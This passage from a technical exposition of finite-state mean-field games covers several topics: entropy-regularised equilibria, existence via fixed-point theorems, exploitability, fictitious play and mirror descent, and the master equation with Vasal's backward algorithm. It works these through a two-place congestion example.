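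### Smoothing the maximum

Another way to obtain a unique and continuous response is to reward players for randomising. Add λ times the entropy −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s) to each period's payoff, where λ > 0 is the temperature. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, recall that the resulting problem has exactly one solution, the softmax rule, which makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The recursion becomes

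V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

where Q now contains the smoothed value at the next date. The sum includes the term for the best action and is at most |A| times that term, where |A| is the number of actions. Hence

max_a Q(s,a) ≤ λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) ≤ max_a Q(s,a) + λ log|A|.

The smoothed value is therefore at least the original value, but it includes entropy bonuses of at most λ log|A| per period. Without the bonuses, the softmax strategy earns at least the original value minus λ log|A| for each remaining decision, or minus λ log|A|/(1−δ) in the discounted problem. But the strategy varies smoothly with Q. Akbaş and colleagues show that if no Q(s,a) changes by more than d, the action probabilities in state s change by at most d/λ in total.

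For a fixed decision problem, the bound is loose at low temperatures. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/λ, at a rate that depends on the problem. When actions tie, the strategy approaches the optimal strategy with the most entropy as λ goes to zero.

In a game, however, the aggregate changes along with the strategy. Against x = 0.6, the softmax rule sends half of the players in A to B at every temperature, not the quarter that the original equilibrium requires. A smoothed equilibrium must therefore have a different aggregate, at which players in A strictly prefer to stay but some move anyway. For the one-decision game the equilibria are:

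| λ | Share of A that moves | Share of B that moves | Share in A at time 1 | Loss to a player in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 44% | 0.520 | 0.074 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 4% | 0.560 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 0% | 0.595 | 0.003 |
| Original game | 25% | 0% | 0.600 | 0 |

The last column shows how much more a player in A would earn, without the bonus, by always staying. At low temperatures this difference is about 0.27λ. It shrinks linearly rather than exponentially because the advantage of staying is proportional to λ. Three players in A must stay for every one who moves, and under the softmax rule those odds require an advantage of λ log 3.

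*Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (2026) accordingly defines the regularised equilibrium as a separate concept, a softmax strategy that responds to the path it generates, and recovers the original equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero. Cui and Koeppl prove that regularised equilibria exist at every positive temperature, and that a regularised equilibrium strategy is an ε-equilibrium of the original game when the temperature is low enough and there are enough players. But they guarantee that repeated best responses converge to a regularised equilibrium only when the temperature is high enough, and the two temperature ranges need not overlap. In their experiments, they could often find a temperature low enough for a good approximation at which the iteration still converged.

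## How do individual best responses become a symmetric equilibrium?

A best response to an assumed path of the aggregate is part of a symmetric equilibrium if the same path results when everyone uses that strategy. The values depend on the whole path, and the path depends on the strategy derived from the values, so we must solve for the values and the path together.

### Two coupled equations

With finitely many states and actions, the conditions are the two equations from the earlier sections:

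V_t(s) = max_a [ r(s,a,m_t) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m_t) V_{t+1}(s′) ], with V_T(s) = g(s,m_T), and

m_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a m_t(s) π_t(a|s) q(s′|s,a,m_t), with m_0 given.

The strategy π links the two equations, because in each state it may use only actions that attain the maximum in the first equation. The first equation is solved backward from T and depends on the entire path of the aggregate. The second is solved forward from time 0 and depends on the strategy. A decision problem for one player can be solved in a single backward pass, but here each pass requires the result of the other.

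Write J(π′;m) for the total payoff of a player who uses π′ against the path m, and m^π for the path that results when everyone uses π. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, define an equilibrium strategy by the condition

J(π;m^π) ≥ J(π′;m^π) for every strategy π′.

This is the earlier condition for a symmetric equilibrium, R(π;π) ≥ R(π′;π), applied to a continuum of players. The path on the right-hand side is still m^π because one deviating player does not change the aggregate. Equivalently, an equilibrium path is a fixed point of the map that takes a path to a best response and then to the path this response generates.

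### The equilibrium of the two-place game

In the two-place game with T = 2 and a moving cost of 0.2, 80% of the players start in A. If they expect this share to persist, everyone in A leaves at once, and the share in A follows the path 0.8, 0, 0. If players instead expect this new path, they expect A to be empty from time 1 onward, so V_1 = (0, −1.2), and at time 0 a player in B gets −0.4 by moving and −1.4 by staying. Everyone in B moves, everyone in A stays, and the path becomes 0.8, 1, 1. If players expect that path, everyone in A leaves again. Repeated best response therefore alternates forever between "all in B" and "all in A".

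In equilibrium some of the players in A must leave while others stay, so both choices must be equally good. Suppose that players move only at time 0, which leaves the same share x in A at times 1 and 2. A player who leaves A pays 0.2 and avoids extra congestion of 2x − 1 in each of two periods. The two choices are equally good if 2(2x − 1) = 0.2, which gives x = 0.55. At time 1 a move would save only 0.1, so nobody moves then, as supposed. The recursion confirms this for the path 0.8, 0.55, 0.55:

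| Time | Place | Stay | Move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.55 − 0.55 = −1.1 | −0.75 − 0.45 = −1.2 | −1.1 |
| 1 | B | −0.45 − 0.45 = −0.9 | −0.65 − 0.55 = −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 0 | A | −0.8 − 1.1 = −1.9 | −1.0 − 0.9 = −1.9 | −1.9 |
| 0 | B | −0.2 − 0.9 = −1.1 | −0.4 − 1.1 = −1.5 | −1.1 |

So V_0 = (−1.9, −1.1). For the share in A to fall from 0.8 to 0.55, each player in A must move with probability 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125.

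The probability 0.3125 comes from the forward equation. As in the one-decision game, the recursion alone does not yield it, because a player in A gets −1.9 whatever their own probability of moving. But if everyone in A moved with probability 1/2, the share of players in A would fall to 0.4. Those who moved would then get −2.2 and those who stayed −1.6, so moving would no longer be optimal.

(The same path results if 31.25% of the players in A move for certain and the rest stay. This is also an equilibrium, in pure strategies, but it is not symmetric.)

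### Existence with a unique best response

Höfer and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when the bracket in the recursion always has a single maximiser. They consider the set of all sequences of distributions that begin with the given m_0. With finitely many states, this set is compact, and it is convex because an average of two such sequences is another one.

The proof begins with an arbitrary path and computes the best response backward. The terminal payoff is continuous in the path by assumption. If V_{t+1} is continuous in the path, then the bracket at time t is jointly continuous in the path and the action. Berge's theorem then implies that V_t is continuous, and so is the maximiser, because it is unique. By induction back to time 0, the whole best response is continuous in the path.

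Next, the proof computes a new path from the best response. Its distribution at time t+1 is the one that would result if players were distributed according to the assumed m_t and used the best response at time t. This is a shortcut, because the forward equation would start from the newly computed distribution at time t and, for most paths, give a different result. At a fixed point the two calculations agree, because m_0 is correct by construction, which makes m_1 correct, and so on up to m_T.

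The combined map is continuous and takes a compact convex set into itself, so in a space of finite dimension it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] must meet the diagonal. In the one-decision game with the quadratic moving cost, if players expect a share x ≥ 1/2 in A, their best responses produce the share 1.6(1 − x). This line crosses the diagonal at x = 8/13, the equilibrium found earlier.

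Repeated best response may not find the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. The line has slope −1.6, so near the equilibrium each round reverses the error and makes it 60% larger. An expected share of 0.6 leads to 0.64, then to 0.576, then to about 0.678.

Höfer and colleagues use nearly the same proof for finitely many players, but apply Brouwer's theorem to strategies instead of paths. They suppose that all the other players use one rule, compute the tagged player's unique best response, and obtain a continuous map from rules to rules. At a fixed point the tagged player uses the same rule as everyone else, which makes the rule a symmetric equilibrium. (These rules also react to the current distribution of the other players, which the next section discusses.)

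### Existence with ties

If several actions can tie, the best response may jump, so Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. In the one-decision game with the original moving cost of 0.2, the resulting share in A drops from 0.8 to 0 as the expected share passes 0.6. At 0.6 the actions tie, which makes every resulting share from 0 to 0.8 possible. The graph therefore contains a vertical segment, which meets the diagonal at 0.6. If all players had to choose the same pure action, the graph would jump across the diagonal without meeting it.

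Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture to maps that assign to each point of a compact convex set a subset of that set. If these subsets are non-empty and convex and the map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Doncel and colleagues use a theorem of this type to prove that an equilibrium exists when payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous in the aggregate, without requiring concavity in the action.

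The set of best responses need not be convex, as the earlier example with mistakes in unvisited states showed, so Kakutani's theorem may not apply to strategies. Doncel and colleagues therefore work with distributions. They assign to each path m the set of all paths of state probabilities that a player can have under some optimal strategy against m. In discrete time with a finite horizon, the proof has four steps.

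The set is not empty, because with finitely many actions the recursion always yields an optimal strategy.

The set is also convex. Finding a best response to a fixed path is a linear program in the probabilities ρ_t(s,a) of being in s and taking a at time t, so an average of two optimal solutions is also optimal. The state probabilities are sums of ρ over actions, so they also form a convex set. Averaging ρ amounts to tossing a coin at the start and then following one of two optimal strategies throughout. The player therefore never combines the first half of one strategy with the second half of the other, the combination that caused the mistakes in the earlier example.

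To show that the graph is closed, let m^k be a sequence of paths converging to m, and let ρ^k be optimal for m^k, with state probabilities that converge to x as k grows. The probabilities lie in a compact set, so a subsequence of the ρ^k converges to some ρ. By continuity, ρ satisfies the constraints for m, does at least as well as any alternative, and has state probabilities x. So x belongs to the set assigned to m.

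Kakutani's theorem then gives a path m that belongs to the set assigned to it. The corresponding strategy plays action a with probability π_t(a|s) = ρ_t(s,a)/m_t(s) wherever m_t(s) > 0, and plays any maximising action in states that nobody visits. This strategy is optimal against m, and m results when everyone uses it.

### A game with no equilibrium

Continuity in the aggregate is essential. Doncel and colleagues give a continuous-time example with two states in which everyone starts in state 1. Action *a* leaves a player's state unchanged and has a payoff of 0. Action *b* moves a player from state 1 to state 2 at rate 1, and players already in state 2 stay there. The payoff from *b* per unit of time is 1 while at most half of the population is in state 2, and −1 when more than half is.

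Nobody leaves state 2, so its share never falls. Let τ be the last time at which the share is at most 1/2, with τ = ∞ if it never exceeds 1/2. The best response is to play *b* until τ and *a* afterward. If everyone does this, the share in state 2 at time t is 1 − e^{−t} until τ and constant from then on. It reaches 1/2 at time ln 2, or about 0.69.

If players expect τ = ln 2, they all stop at that moment, the share stays at exactly 1/2, and *b* remains profitable forever, so the true τ is infinite. If they expect any later τ, they continue past ln 2, the share immediately exceeds 1/2, and the true τ is ln 2. No expectation is correct, so the game has no equilibrium. Randomising does not help, because the players are never indifferent between the two actions.

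The outcome depends on the payoff at a single point. If the payoff from *b* were −1 when the share was exactly 1/2, stopping at ln 2 would be an equilibrium.

### Stationary and oblivious equilibrium

When a game has no last period, it is often easier to look for an equilibrium in which the aggregate does not change. A stationary equilibrium consists of a constant distribution m and a strategy π(a|s) that does not depend on time. The strategy is optimal in the discounted problem with m held fixed, and the distribution reproduces itself:

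m(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a m(s) π(a|s) q(s′|s,a,m).

A single value function then replaces a sequence of them, but this requires a distribution that reproduces itself. Saldi and colleagues point out that earlier work by Adlakha and others assumes that every time-independent strategy has such a distribution. *Bench-MFG* makes the stronger assumption that each has exactly one.

The two-place game does not satisfy the stronger assumption, because every distribution stays the same if nobody moves. Suppose the game goes on forever with δ = 0.9 and a moving cost of 0.2. If a constant share x > 1/2 is in A, a player who leaves saves 2x − 1 in every later period, which is worth 9(2x − 1) today. Nobody leaves if this is at most 0.2, which means x is at most about 0.511. By symmetry, every share from about 0.489 to 0.511 gives a stationary equilibrium in which nobody moves.

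A population with 80% in A is not in any of these equilibria. It has an equilibrium path on which players in A move at time 0 with probability 0.361, so the share in A falls from 0.8 to 0.511 and stays there. If 80% began in B instead, the share in A would settle at 0.489. The stationary conditions alone do not determine the first move or the final share.

Gomes and colleagues give conditions under which the stationary solution describes long finite games well. They fix the initial distribution and the terminal payoff and make the game longer. As its length grows, the distribution and the differences in value between states in the middle of the game approach the stationary solution exponentially fast. Their assumptions include a sufficiently strong penalty for crowding.

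Economists who study industries use a related concept, which Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) call oblivious equilibrium in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*. Each firm bases its decisions on its own state, such as product quality, and on the long-run average state of the industry, ignoring current information about its competitors. The strategy must be optimal given the long-run average, and that average must result when all firms use the strategy.

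Oblivious strategies are easier to compute. Twenty firms can be spread over ten quality levels in about 10 million ways, and a strategy that reacts to competitors must specify an action for each, whereas an oblivious strategy specifies only ten actions. Weintraub and colleagues prove that oblivious equilibria closely approximate Markov perfect equilibria in large markets if the distribution of firm states satisfies a "light-tail" condition, which in effect requires very large firms to be rare. In the 2005 working-paper version, they report that the approximation is often useful for industries with hundreds of firms and sometimes even for tens. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, notes that the approach has difficulties when a few firms dominate or when shocks affect the whole industry.

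The long-run average is also a poor approximation of the industry's state in the first few years after a policy change. To study those years, *Nonstationary Oblivious Equilibrium* assumes that every firm knows the industry's initial state but never updates that knowledge. Each firm then plans for a path that gives the industry's state at each date, as a player does in a mean-field equilibrium with a given m_0.

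### Exploitability

Algorithms usually stop at an approximate equilibrium, so we need a measure of the remaining error. The exploitability of a strategy π is the most that a single player can gain by deviating when everyone else uses π:

E(π) = max_{π′} J(π′;m^π) − J(π;m^π).

The exploitability of π is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is a mean-field equilibrium strategy. Guo and Laurière call π an ε-equilibrium if its exploitability is at most ε.

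To compute it, one runs the forward equation to find m^π and then the Bellman recursion to find the values V_t against that path. Let z_t(s,a) be the amount by which V_t(s) exceeds the bracket for action a, i.e. the loss from taking a once and acting optimally afterward. Guo and Laurière derive an identity from linear-programming duality that implies

E(π) = Σ_t Σ_s Σ_a ρ_t(s,a) z_t(s,a),

where ρ_t(s,a) is now the share of the population that is in s and takes a at time t. Exploitability is thus the sum of all one-step losses, weighted by how many players incur them.

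If nobody moves in the two-period game, the 80% who stay in A lose 0.6 at time 0 and 0.4 at time 1, so the exploitability is 0.8·0.6 + 0.8·0.4 = 0.8. If everyone in A leaves at once, the exploitability is 2.12. If players in A move with probability 0.3 instead of 0.3125, the share in A becomes 0.56 and each player who stays loses 0.04, so the exploitability is 0.56·0.04 = 0.0224.

### Averaging over rounds

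Since repeated best response can cycle, most algorithms change the assumed path gradually. In round k, they compute a best response π_k to the path m^{k−1} and set

m^k = (1 − λ_k) m^{k−1} + λ_k m^{π_k}.

Setting λ_k = 1 gives repeated best response, and a smaller constant gives damped iteration. Fictitious play uses λ_k = 1/(k+1), which makes m^k the plain average of the initial guess and all the paths generated so far.

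Damping works well if the best response is continuous. In the one-decision game with the quadratic moving cost, λ = 1/2 changes the error factor from −1.6 to −0.3, so the iteration converges quickly. A constant λ is less effective when the best response jumps. In the two-period game with λ = 0.1, everyone leaves A whenever its assumed share is above 0.55, so the assumed share falls by a tenth of its value. When it is a little below 0.55, nobody moves and the assumed share rises toward 0.8. It therefore keeps moving between 0.495 and 0.575.

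In fictitious play the steps shrink, and the assumed share settles. The first six rounds, starting from 0.8, are:

| Round | Assumed share in A | Best response | Resulting share | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | All leave A | 0 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | All leave B | 1 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.600 | All leave A | 0 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.450 | Nobody moves | 0.8 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.520 | Nobody moves | 0.8 | 0.567 |
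| 6 | 0.567 | All leave A | 0 | 0.486 |

(In round 4 of the table, the players in B are indifferent and are assumed to stay.) After k rounds, the average is within 0.55/(k+1) of the equilibrium share. The individual best responses never converge. In the long run, everyone leaves A in 5 of every 16 rounds, which matches the equilibrium probability of 0.3125, and nobody moves in the other 11. An algorithm must return the average strategy, not the latest one.

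This game belongs to a class for which convergence is well understood. In a potential game, the equilibrium conditions coincide with the conditions for maximising a single function of the population's behaviour. Guo and Laurière's example is a congestion penalty proportional to the number of players who make the same choice. For the two-place game the function is

−½ Σ_t [ m_t(A)² + m_t(B)² ] − 0.2 × (total share of players who move).

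If players move only from A to B at time 0, the derivative of the potential with respect to the later share x is 2.2 − 4x, which is zero at x = 0.55. Because the potential is concave, gradual ascent leads to its maximum at this point. *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) notes that fictitious play in potential games is equivalent to an optimisation method called the generalized Frank-Wolfe algorithm. With weights λ_k = p/(k+p), the error shrinks at the rate k^{−p}, and later work extended this rate to games without a potential. *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) shows that gradient descent on a related control problem also converges to an equilibrium of the associated potential game, under very general assumptions.

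Other guarantees rely on monotonicity, a condition that in effect makes crowded states less attractive (see the section on several equilibria). *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves under this condition that fictitious play converges in smoothed games where players choose when to stop. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) studies continuous-time fictitious play, with time s, for risk-averse players in several populations. The exploitability φ satisfies dφ/ds ≤ −φ/s, so s·φ(s) never increases and φ(s) ≤ φ(1)/s.

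### Mirror descent

Online mirror descent does not compute a best response at all. In each round, it evaluates the current strategy on the path that this strategy generates. The result is a number Q_j(s,a), the payoff from taking a once and then returning to the strategy. (For a game with a last period, these numbers also carry the date.) The next strategy is a softmax of the accumulated numbers:

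π_k(a|s) is proportional to exp( η Σ_{j<k} Q_j(s,a) ), where η > 0 is the learning rate.

Mirror descent can give tied actions unequal probabilities, unlike the softmax rule with a fixed temperature, because it accumulates advantages. The accumulated advantage of moving over staying changes until the two actions tie, and it can stop at any value. With η = 1, a value of log(5/11), or about −0.79, gives the equilibrium probability of moving, 0.3125.

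### How the methods compare

*Bench-MFG* compares these methods on stationary games. It includes a class of "contractive" games, in which plain repeated best response always converges, but notes that this class contains no interesting games with discrete states and actions. Its example is a game in which the penalty for switching is so large that staying is the best response to every distribution. This limitation agrees with Cui and Koeppl's result on fixed rules for ties.

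Plain iteration nevertheless did well on many randomly generated games. The table gives the mean exploitability over ten games of each type. The two types differ both in size and in how the aggregate enters payoffs and transitions. The particle swarm, a new method, keeps many candidate strategies and moves them toward those with the lowest exploitability.

| Method | 5 states, 5 actions | 25 states, 10 actions |
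|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 1.65 | 0.0002 |
| Damped iteration | 1.45 | 0.00003 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.0003 |
| Mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 4.02 |

The good results for plain iteration on the larger games are consistent with the theory. If every player has a strictly best action at the equilibrium, the best response is constant nearby, and an iteration that comes close enough reaches the equilibrium in one step. Repeated best response has trouble when the equilibrium requires players to randomise, as in the two-place game. In the smaller games, the standard deviations for plain iteration, damped iteration and fictitious play were two to three times the means, which suggests that a few hard games account for most of the error.

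With 400 states, plain iteration, damped iteration and fictitious play all kept mean exploitability below 0.001, while the particle swarm's was about 5.3. The swarm took about 432 seconds, fictitious play took 274, and the other methods took between 173 and 181.

Mirror descent did much better on the hand-built games, particularly on cyclic ones such as a version of rock-paper-scissors, but it required careful tuning. Fictitious play converged even in some games that lack monotonicity, where no theorem guarantees convergence. But low exploitability does not show which equilibrium a method has found. In a game with two beach bars where players prefer to be near others, mirror descent and the particle swarm found different equilibria.

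### Learning from samples

When r and q are unknown, reinforcement learning can estimate the best response in each round, while the averaging over rounds stays the same. *Bench-MFG* tested this in fictitious play on a game with one beach bar, using two standard deep-learning methods, PPO and DQN. Their final exploitability was similar to that of exact best responses, although exploitability differed in earlier rounds.

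Learning also makes exploitability harder to measure. If a learned response falls short of the true best response, the estimated gain from deviating is too small and the strategy looks closer to equilibrium than it is. *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025) therefore computes the best response by dynamic programming when it evaluates its learned strategies. It does this for 30 initial distributions in each of two tasks, in which a crowd spreads out through one room or four.

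## What changes when the value depends on the current aggregate?

In the recursions so far, the value V_t(s) takes only the player's own state as an argument. The aggregate enters through the path m_0, …, m_T, which the player takes as given. This is exact if the path is deterministic and no single player can alter it, because the date alone then determines m_t. Carmona and Delarue (2014) show in *The Master Equation for Large Population Equilibriums* that, in a very large population, random shocks that hit each player separately average out and leave a deterministic path, while a shock that hits everyone makes the path random (a later section covers such shocks).

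Even when the path is deterministic, the values computed along it hold only on that path. In the two-place game with T = 2, the equilibrium path has 55% of the players in A at time 1, and V_1(A) = −1.1. Suppose a blocked road unexpectedly leaves 70% in A. The calculation below shows that a player in A can then expect −1.3 and that one in seven of the players there should leave, although everyone stays under the original plan.

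### A few players

Such surprises are common with few players, because each player's random choices noticeably change the aggregate. Suppose two players play the two-place game, again with T = 2 and a moving cost of 0.2, and each loses 1 in any period that both spend in the same place, including the final one. If they are together at time 1, each moves with probability 0.4 and has a value of −1.6. If they are apart, both can stay where they are, and each has a value of 0. (Trading places is also an equilibrium in that case.) The value of being in A at time 1 therefore depends on where the other player is, so a single number V_1(A) cannot represent it. Knowing the time does not determine whether the players are together, because two players who start together each move with probability 0.4375 at time 0 and are together again at time 1 about half the time.

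The distribution of the other players must therefore be part of the state. Höfer and colleagues give the exact recursion for n players who all use one rule π. Let z be the distribution of the n − 1 players other than the tagged one. With a general transition law, the recursion is

V_t(s,z) = sup_a [ r(s,a,z) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,z) E V_{t+1}(s′,z′) ], with V_T(s,z) = g(s,z).

The expectation E averages over z′, the random distribution of the other players' states at the next date. The probabilities of z′ depend on the distribution that each of those players sees. A player in state y sees z with their own state removed and the tagged player's state s added, which is z + (e_s − e_y)/(n−1), where e_s puts all its weight on s. All players in y apply π to this distribution and move independently, so the numbers who go from y to each state are multinomial. Adding these numbers over all y and dividing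 by n−1 gives z′.

The tagged player also uses the rule π, so π must attain the supremum in this recursion. All the distributions the players see come from one head count of the whole group, so once V_{t+1} is known, the conditions for different head counts at a given date can be solved separately. The two-player game has three such counts: both players in A, both in B, and one in each.

Symmetry makes the problem much smaller. Without it, each player has a separate value function defined on the list of everyone's states, and twenty firms with ten quality levels have 10^20 such lists. With symmetry, all players share one value function, defined on about 69 million pairs (s,z) at each date.

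### The master equation

For a continuum of players, the randomness in the next distribution disappears, and the recursion becomes

V_t(s,m) = sup_a [ r(s,a,m) + Σ_{s′} q(s′|s,a,m) V_{t+1}(s′,m′) ], with V_T(s,m) = g(s,m), where

m′(s′) = Σ_y Σ_b m(y) π_t(b|y,m) q(s′|y,b,m).

This is the master equation in discrete time, which Höfer and colleagues call the mean-field Nash-Lasry-Lions equation. The formula for m′ is the forward equation from the previous section, except that the rule now also depends on m.

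The equation has two unknowns, V and π, and π appears on both sides. At each m, π may use only actions that attain the supremum, but π also determines the m′ inside the bracket. In the one-player recursion, knowing tomorrow's value is enough to find today's best action, but here a player in A who knows the whole function V_{t+1} must also know what everyone in A and B is about to do. Every date and every m therefore requires a fixed point, in which the choices in all states are optimal given the m′ they jointly produce.

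The two-place game is simple enough to solve for every m. Write x for the share of players in A, so that V_2(A,x) = −x and V_2(B,x) = −(1−x). At time 1 only one decision is left, and as in the earlier one-decision game, players in A are indifferent when the next share is 0.6. If x is above 0.6, each of them therefore leaves with probability (x − 0.6)/x, which brings the next share to exactly 0.6. By symmetry, the next share is 0.4 if x is below 0.4. In between, nobody moves and it stays at x. If y_1(x) denotes this next share, then

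V_1(A,x) = −x − y_1(x) and V_1(B,x) = −(1−x) − (1 − y_1(x)).

These functions go into the bracket at time 0, where the same reasoning gives thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55. The thresholds are closer together because a move at time 0 pays off in two periods rather than one. The next share y_0(x) is the point of the interval from 0.45 to 0.55 that is nearest to x, and

V_0(A,x) = −x − 2y_0(x) and V_0(B,x) = −(1−x) − 2(1 − y_0(x)).

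| Share in A at time 0 | Who moves at time 0 | Share in A at times 1 and 2 | V_0(A,x) | V_0(B,x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45% of A | 0.55 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.8 | 31.25% of A | 0.55 | −1.9 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | Nobody | 0.50 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 21.4% of B | 0.45 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The row for 0.8 is the equilibrium found earlier by solving for the whole path at once. The other rows need no further calculation. The formula for V_1 also applies to the case of the blocked road. With x = 0.7 at time 1, players in A leave with probability 0.1/0.7, and their value is −0.7 − 0.6 = −1.3.

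### Markov perfect equilibrium and equilibrium paths

A Markov perfect equilibrium of the mean-field game is a rule π_t(a|s,m) that is optimal from every date, own state and distribution when everyone else uses it. To test the rule at a given date t and distribution m, one computes the path of distributions it generates from there and checks whether a player could do better against that path. Höfer and colleagues compare the rule only with strategies that depend on time and own state. This restriction does not weaken the test, because the path is deterministic.

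They show that a rule is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if it solves the master equation together with some function V. The same correspondence holds between symmetric equilibria of the n-player game and solutions of the recursion in (s,z). Once the others' rule is fixed, the tagged player faces a one-player decision problem with state (s,m), or (s,z) with n players. Both results therefore follow from the earlier one about choosing a maximising action in every state.

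A single solution also gives an equilibrium path from any starting distribution m_0. Applying π_0(·|·,m_0) to m_0 gives m_1, applying π_1(·|·,m_1) to m_1 gives m_2, and so on to T. Höfer and colleagues show that this path, together with the values V_t(s,m_t), satisfies the coupled backward and forward equations of the previous section, so the V_t(s) in those equations equals V_t(s,m_t) along the path.

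Cohen, Laurière and Zell (2024), in *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation*, describe the reverse construction in continuous time. For each date t and distribution m, they take the equilibrium path that starts there and let V_t(s,m) be the value in state s at the start of that path. Their assumptions ensure that each starting point has only one equilibrium path, and under them V solves the master equation. If some starting points have several equilibrium paths, the path selected from m_1 must continue the selected path that led to m_1.

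### Vasal's backward algorithm

Vasal (2019), in *Markov perfect equilibria in non-stationary mean-field games*, turns the master equation into an algorithm, which later papers call sequential decomposition. It separates the rule into two parts. A prescription γ gives the action probabilities for each own state, and a function θ_t assigns a prescription to each distribution m. The algorithm sets the value after the last date to zero and works backward. At each date, and for every m, it looks for a prescription γ such that, in every state s, γ(·|s) maximises the expected value of

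r(s,a,m) + δ V_{t+1}(s′, φ(m,γ)),

where φ(m,γ) is the next distribution if everyone follows γ. The maximisation varies the player's own action probabilities but holds φ(m,γ) fixed. The maximised value becomes V_t(s,m), and the algorithm moves on to date t−1.

Vasal proves that any rule found this way is a Markov perfect equilibrium, even against deviations that use the player's full history. The algorithm can also find every Markov perfect equilibrium, provided one picks the right fixed point wherever there are several. The discounted game without a last period has no final date to work backward from, so one has to solve for a single value V(s,m) and a single function θ together.

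In Vasal's main example, computers in a network are healthy or infected. Without a repair, a healthy computer becomes infected with probability 0.9, and an infected one stays infected. A repair lowers the computer's payoff by 0.5 and leaves it healthy in the next period. Being infected lowers the payoff in each period by 0.2 plus the infected share of the network. The discount factor δ is 0.9.

Nobody repairs at the last date, since there is no later benefit. At the date before, an infected computer's owner wants to repair if the next infected share will exceed 0.356. For a healthy computer the threshold is 0.417, because it has a 10% chance of escaping infection anyway. The fixed points for three distributions are:

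| Infected share now | Healthy that repair | Infected that repair | Infected share next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | – | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 100% | 0.417 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 78% | 0.356 |

Owners of healthy computers are most likely to repair them when the whole network is healthy, because without repairs 90% of it would be infected one period later. Vasal's numerical solution to the infinite-horizon game has the same pattern, with repair probabilities that never fall as the healthy share rises.

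Vasal, Mishra and Vishwanath (2020), in *Sequential decomposition of graphon mean field games*, extend the algorithm to players who are affected mainly by their neighbours in a large network. The aggregate becomes a collection of distributions, one for each position in the network. They state that decomposing the problem by date reduces its complexity from exponential to linear in the length of the game. That comparison concerns only the number of dates, because the algorithm still has to cover every possible aggregate at each date, and the aggregate is much larger here.

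### When a date has no fixed point

Vasal states that a fixed point exists at every date if r and q are continuous in m. The proof is indirect, combining an existence result for Markov perfect equilibria with the fact that the algorithm can find them all. This does not imply that the algorithm can continue from every solution it might choose at later dates.

Suppose everyone starts in A and can move to B for free at time 0. At time 1, each player picks L or R and earns the share of players who pick the same. Players in B also earn the share who pick L, and players in A also earn the share who pick R. The payoffs are continuous in the joint distribution of states and actions. "Everyone picks L" and "everyone picks R" are both equilibria at time 1, whatever the share in B. Let the algorithm choose L if at most half of the players are in B, and R otherwise. Being in B is then worth 1 more than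 being in A in the first case and 1 less in the second. At time 0, everyone would move if at most half were going to be in B, and nobody would move if more than half were, so no fixed point exists. If the algorithm instead chose L at every distribution, everyone moving to B would be a fixed point.

The jump in V_1 causes the trouble, and such jumps also occur in published solutions. In *Social herding in mean field games* (Vasal, 2023), players repeatedly choose between two products and earn more from the popular one. When personal taste has a weight of 0.2 in the payoff, everyone buys the same product if the share who prefer it is close to 1. For intermediate shares, players' choices depend on their tastes. The reported value functions jump where players switch between these two behaviors.

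Höfer and colleagues avoid jumps by tracking how strongly V_t depends on m. If V_{t+1} depends on m weakly enough, relative to the concavity of the stage payoff in the action, the best response at date t is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. A shorter time step helps because a given probability of moving then requires a higher rate of moving, which costs more. In the one-decision game with 80% of players starting in A, suppose a step of length h makes the moving cost a²/(2h). Players in A who expect a share x ≥ 1/2 choose a = h(2x−1), as long as this is at most 1. Each error in the expected share is then multiplied by −1.6h, so the response is a contraction near the equilibrium if h is below 0.625. It is not a contraction at h = 1, the case treated earlier.

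But the bound on how much V_t can change with m grows with each step backward. Höfer and colleagues therefore solve the master equation only for short horizons and short steps, unless the payoffs satisfy a further condition such as monotonicity (see the next section). Their existence proof for n players works for any horizon. That game has finitely many distributions z, so a jump between two of them does not invalidate the proof.

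### Continuous time

Lions introduced the master equation in continuous time, in lectures at the Collège de France. Let a(s′) be the rate at which a player moves to s′, and let D_{y→s′}V be the rate at which V changes as players shift from y to s′. For finitely many states, the equation that Cohen and colleagues study becomes, in terms of payoffs,

−∂V/∂t = sup_a [ r(s,a,m) + Σ_{s′≠s} a(s′)(V(s′,m) − V(s,m)) ] + Σ_y Σ_{s′≠y} m(y) π(s′|y,m) D_{y→s′}V(s,m).

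The last term replaces the change from m to m′. Over an instant, the other players barely change m, so the best action depends only on V at the current m, and there is no longer a separate fixed point at each date. But V must now be differentiable in the distribution. The discrete equation contains no derivatives, so it makes sense even if V has kinks or jumps, as Höfer and colleagues point out.

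### The cost of covering every distribution

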